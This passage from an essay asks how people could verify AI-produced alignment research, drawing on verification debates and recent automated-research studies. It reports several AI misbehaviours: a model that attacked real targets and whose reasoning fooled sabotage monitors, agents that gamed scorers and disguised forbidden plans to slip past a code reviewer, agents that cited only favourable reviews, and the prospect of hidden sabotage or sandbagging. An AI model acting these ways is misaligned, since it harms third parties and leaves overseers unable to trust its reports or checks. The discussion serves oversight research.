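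At first Anthropic largely accepted this explanation, reporting in July that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

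Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this serious. The company has since recreated parts of the incidents as new tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems, and the only way to be certain would be to let the models attack real targets.

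Scoring can also go wrong. Some benchmarks use a fixed rule, such as matching an answer against a list, but for open-ended conversations researchers usually have another language model judge the transcript. Persuasive reasoning can mislead that model, but it has no effect on a proof checker's kernel, although a kernel can have bugs. When Anthropic ran its new monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

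### Is checking easier than doing the work?

People who want AI systems to do alignment research often point out that someone else's work is easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Instagram's website, another of his examples, took engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

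The Instagram example also suggests a limit. A visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site is leaking passwords.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* against the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes from thinking mainly about the problems computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check.

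His counterexample is about computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Checking that a stranger's program stops may therefore be much harder than writing it was.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the person checking can refuse anything unclear. If they ask for a program that stops and get one they can't understand, they can ask for another. Christiano made the same point with a pile of sand that has to be more than six inches tall. It is very hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the checker can ask for a taller one.

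Lean works in much this way, since the author has to supply any missing step. The policy rejects some correct work, but mathematicians can accept this because so many true theorems have proofs that a kernel can check. Christiano's reply is less helpful when nobody knows how to produce a clear version of an argument. A customer who sends back every unclear argument that a powerful model will never deceive anyone may end up with no argument at all.

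Wentworth answered that an adversary won't stick to borderline cases, but will look for work that seems clear and is wrong. Christiano thought other AI systems could help by pointing out flaws. A security hole in a large program is very hard to find, but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in code, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

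Christiano asked for an example of a security hole that stays hard to confirm even after someone has explained it. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such holes, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He also pointed to juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's case and are still unreliable. Another participant objected that juries may be unreliable for other reasons. Wentworth's first point seems stronger than his second, but it leaves open whether such holes are common.

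Much of the disagreement depends on which claim people want to check. One convincing transcript is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives its users, but showing that it never does means ruling out deception in every possible conversation, and a critic who finds none may not have looked in the right place. Mathematicians face the same imbalance, but they can sometimes find a proof that covers every case. Alignment researchers have no comparable method for a large model's behaviour. Christiano and Leike's AI critics should therefore be very good at disproving safety claims but much less useful for proving them.

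### Carlsmith's distinction

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear numerical measure improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. He counts mathematics as normal science because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and mostly have to think about the argument.

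Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about handing that part to AI systems because scientists have a good record of evaluating such work. Philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He hopes AI systems can first do much of the empirical work, including experiments on how to supervise AI systems, and that the results will help people evaluate the conceptual work. In a later discussion, he agreed that what ultimately matters is how easy the work is to verify, and named experimental feedback and formal methods as two of the most important factors.

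People can also evaluate the researcher instead of the research. An AI system that has done well on hundreds of problems with known answers has earned some trust on problems without them. For conceptual research, such a record may be the best evidence available, but relying on it assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody can check the answer. A system secretly working against its developers could do honest work wherever they can check it and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith therefore thinks people would need much stricter standards if they suspected such sabotage.

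Honest systems could also mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). On such tasks, AI agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The researchers set aside deliberate sabotage and the case where nobody finds a solution, in which, they note, people at least know that they have failed.

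More studies wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose 20 studies all conclude that a model is honest. Their agreement is reassuring if each study has a different small weakness. But if they all use a judge model that overlooks misleading but true statements, the last 19 add almost no evidence about whether the model makes such statements.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues' study, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is the better of two recent tests of how AI systems perform when researchers can turn the goal into a number. For each of the ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

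The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark.

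The researchers added several safeguards:

- The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether.
- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
- Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
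- Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards.

For all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a final test with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

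The gains were partial, so the word "mitigate" in the title is accurate. In two of the study's runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The check for side effects was also weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the samples were too small for the check to reliably catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

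### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the comparison favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents learned from repeated attempts. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates its score. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems, and see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine rather than as a direct comparison. They paid the researchers $150 an hour,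 while computing for the agents cost about $4 an hour.

A separate experiment better shows what people added. The researchers compared 30 new runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. For this kind of task, people probably contributed most by choosing the benchmarks.

### What played the checker's part

The benchmarks and monitors took the place of Lean's kernel, and some agents tried to exploit them. A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In ten, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 was among the methods the study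 reported, though one rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard by chance.

Lean's kernel gives the same answer each time it checks a proof, but resubmitting unchanged work here could raise a score without improving the model. The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor, the reviewer and the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and another Claude model served as both auditor and judge in the final Petri tests. If these models all miss the same kind of problem, none of the safeguards would reveal it.

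The evidence shows that the methods improved small models' behaviour on several different tests. It doesn't show that the models became honest in general, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that. They warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to evaluate.

A follow-up experiment, on a model much closer to a commercial product, depended even more on the scorer. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score on Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The main study had used Petri only as a final test. Here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

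The earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one, a problem with a measurable goal.

### AI researchers without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research questions that have no numerical score to improve. They took the questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was close to alignment research and studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each paper's main question, six days, $3,000 for using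 the model, and further credit for experiments. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

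The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents' starting ideas resembled the original researchers' ideas, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

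The second agent tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data from the model's internal signals. When they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such signals would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Lean would reject a general theorem supported only by six examples, but in experimental research a reader has to notice that the conclusion goes further than the evidence.

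In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The AI reviewers recognized bad papers that the agents couldn't improve, but this is weak evidence that checking is easier. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognized a good paper.

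### How far to trust the expert graders

Here the original authors, rather than a proof checker, judged the work. They were well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, which they disclose. To let others judge, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and as much of the agents' work as they could without revealing the still-unpublished paper.

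Expert judgement can vary a lot even without these biases. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The verdicts on the two AI-written papers are probably more reliable, because the faults were serious and the AI reviewers found many of them too. A repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also produced an underpowered study with no new contribution.

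Two papers can't establish how often agents fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. The studies also set different standards, as Chen and colleagues asked for a higher score while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper. It is therefore too early to say that the lack of a score caused the failures, but the pattern fits Carlsmith's expectation that AI systems will automate easily measured work first.

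### Deciding on the test before seeing the result

Mathematicians have several habits that make a result more trustworthy even when nobody runs a proof checker. One is having someone other than the prover state the problem, as Formal Conjectures did for several major results of 2026. In alignment research, one team could define deception, write the tests and decide what counts as success before another team, or an AI system, starts training. Chen and colleagues did some of this by choosing the benchmarks themselves and hiding one from the agents.

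The arrangement would prevent a developer from redefining deception to suit whatever its method fixes, and would make it harder to train on the test. But if the first team forgot about true but misleading statements, as in the case of the car dealer's chatbot, the second team could do everything right and still leave the problem in place. Hidden tests also don't help much with a model that can tell it is being tested.

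### Checking again with different tools

Alignment researchers can apply the idea behind Lean's independent kernels by combining behavioural tests, judge models from different companies, and studies of a model's internals, preferably run by different people.

Anthropic corrected its account of the Mythos 5 incident after using several methods in this way. It has also given METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, broad access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that it had missed in its first search, which covered about 141,000. One of them contained the fourth incident.

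A second investigation can expose a broken scorer, a configuration mistake or an explanation that someone accepted too easily. It is less helpful when its results differ from those of the first. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, programmers can trace the difference to a particular step and settle it. Two alignment tests, however, may disagree because they measure different things. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent that had to find an unusual method for reducing sycophancy matched or beat the ordinary agents on the benchmarks but did worse under Petri. Judging which result was right requires a decision about what counts as sycophancy. Even consistent results will be misleading if a model behaves well in every test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

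### Publishing the failures

Mathematicians have asked AI companies to disclose their models' failed attempts, and developers of safety methods could disclose theirs too. Readers can discount the winning method's score only if they know it was the best of 150 attempts. Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI-written papers that pass peer review, since a developer can submit many and mention only those that a conference accepts.

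Reports of unsuccessful attacks would be useful too. "We found no deception" is much more informative if the testers add that they spent 2,000 hours looking and list the methods they tried. But researchers can only publish the failures they know about. If a flawed judge scored a deceptive model as honest, researchers would record the experiment as a success. An AI system could also hold back its best ideas, and its list of failed attempts would look like an honest effort.

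### Keeping a public record

Tao's wiki gave mathematicians one place to see which AI results were new, partial or wrong. Alignment researchers could keep a similar record of safety claims, listing for each claim the exact model version, the definition and tests behind it, and any later replication or correction.

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a version of their study on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since weakened its claims. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog version also stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The current version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and language models do some of the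 scoring.

A public record would help readers avoid relying on claims that researchers had since weakened or withdrawn. It wouldn't reveal undiscovered errors, and an entry with no corrections might be one that nobody had examined. It would also need more upkeep than a list of theorems, because a correct Lean proof stays correct, while a claim about a model's honesty may stop being true after further training.
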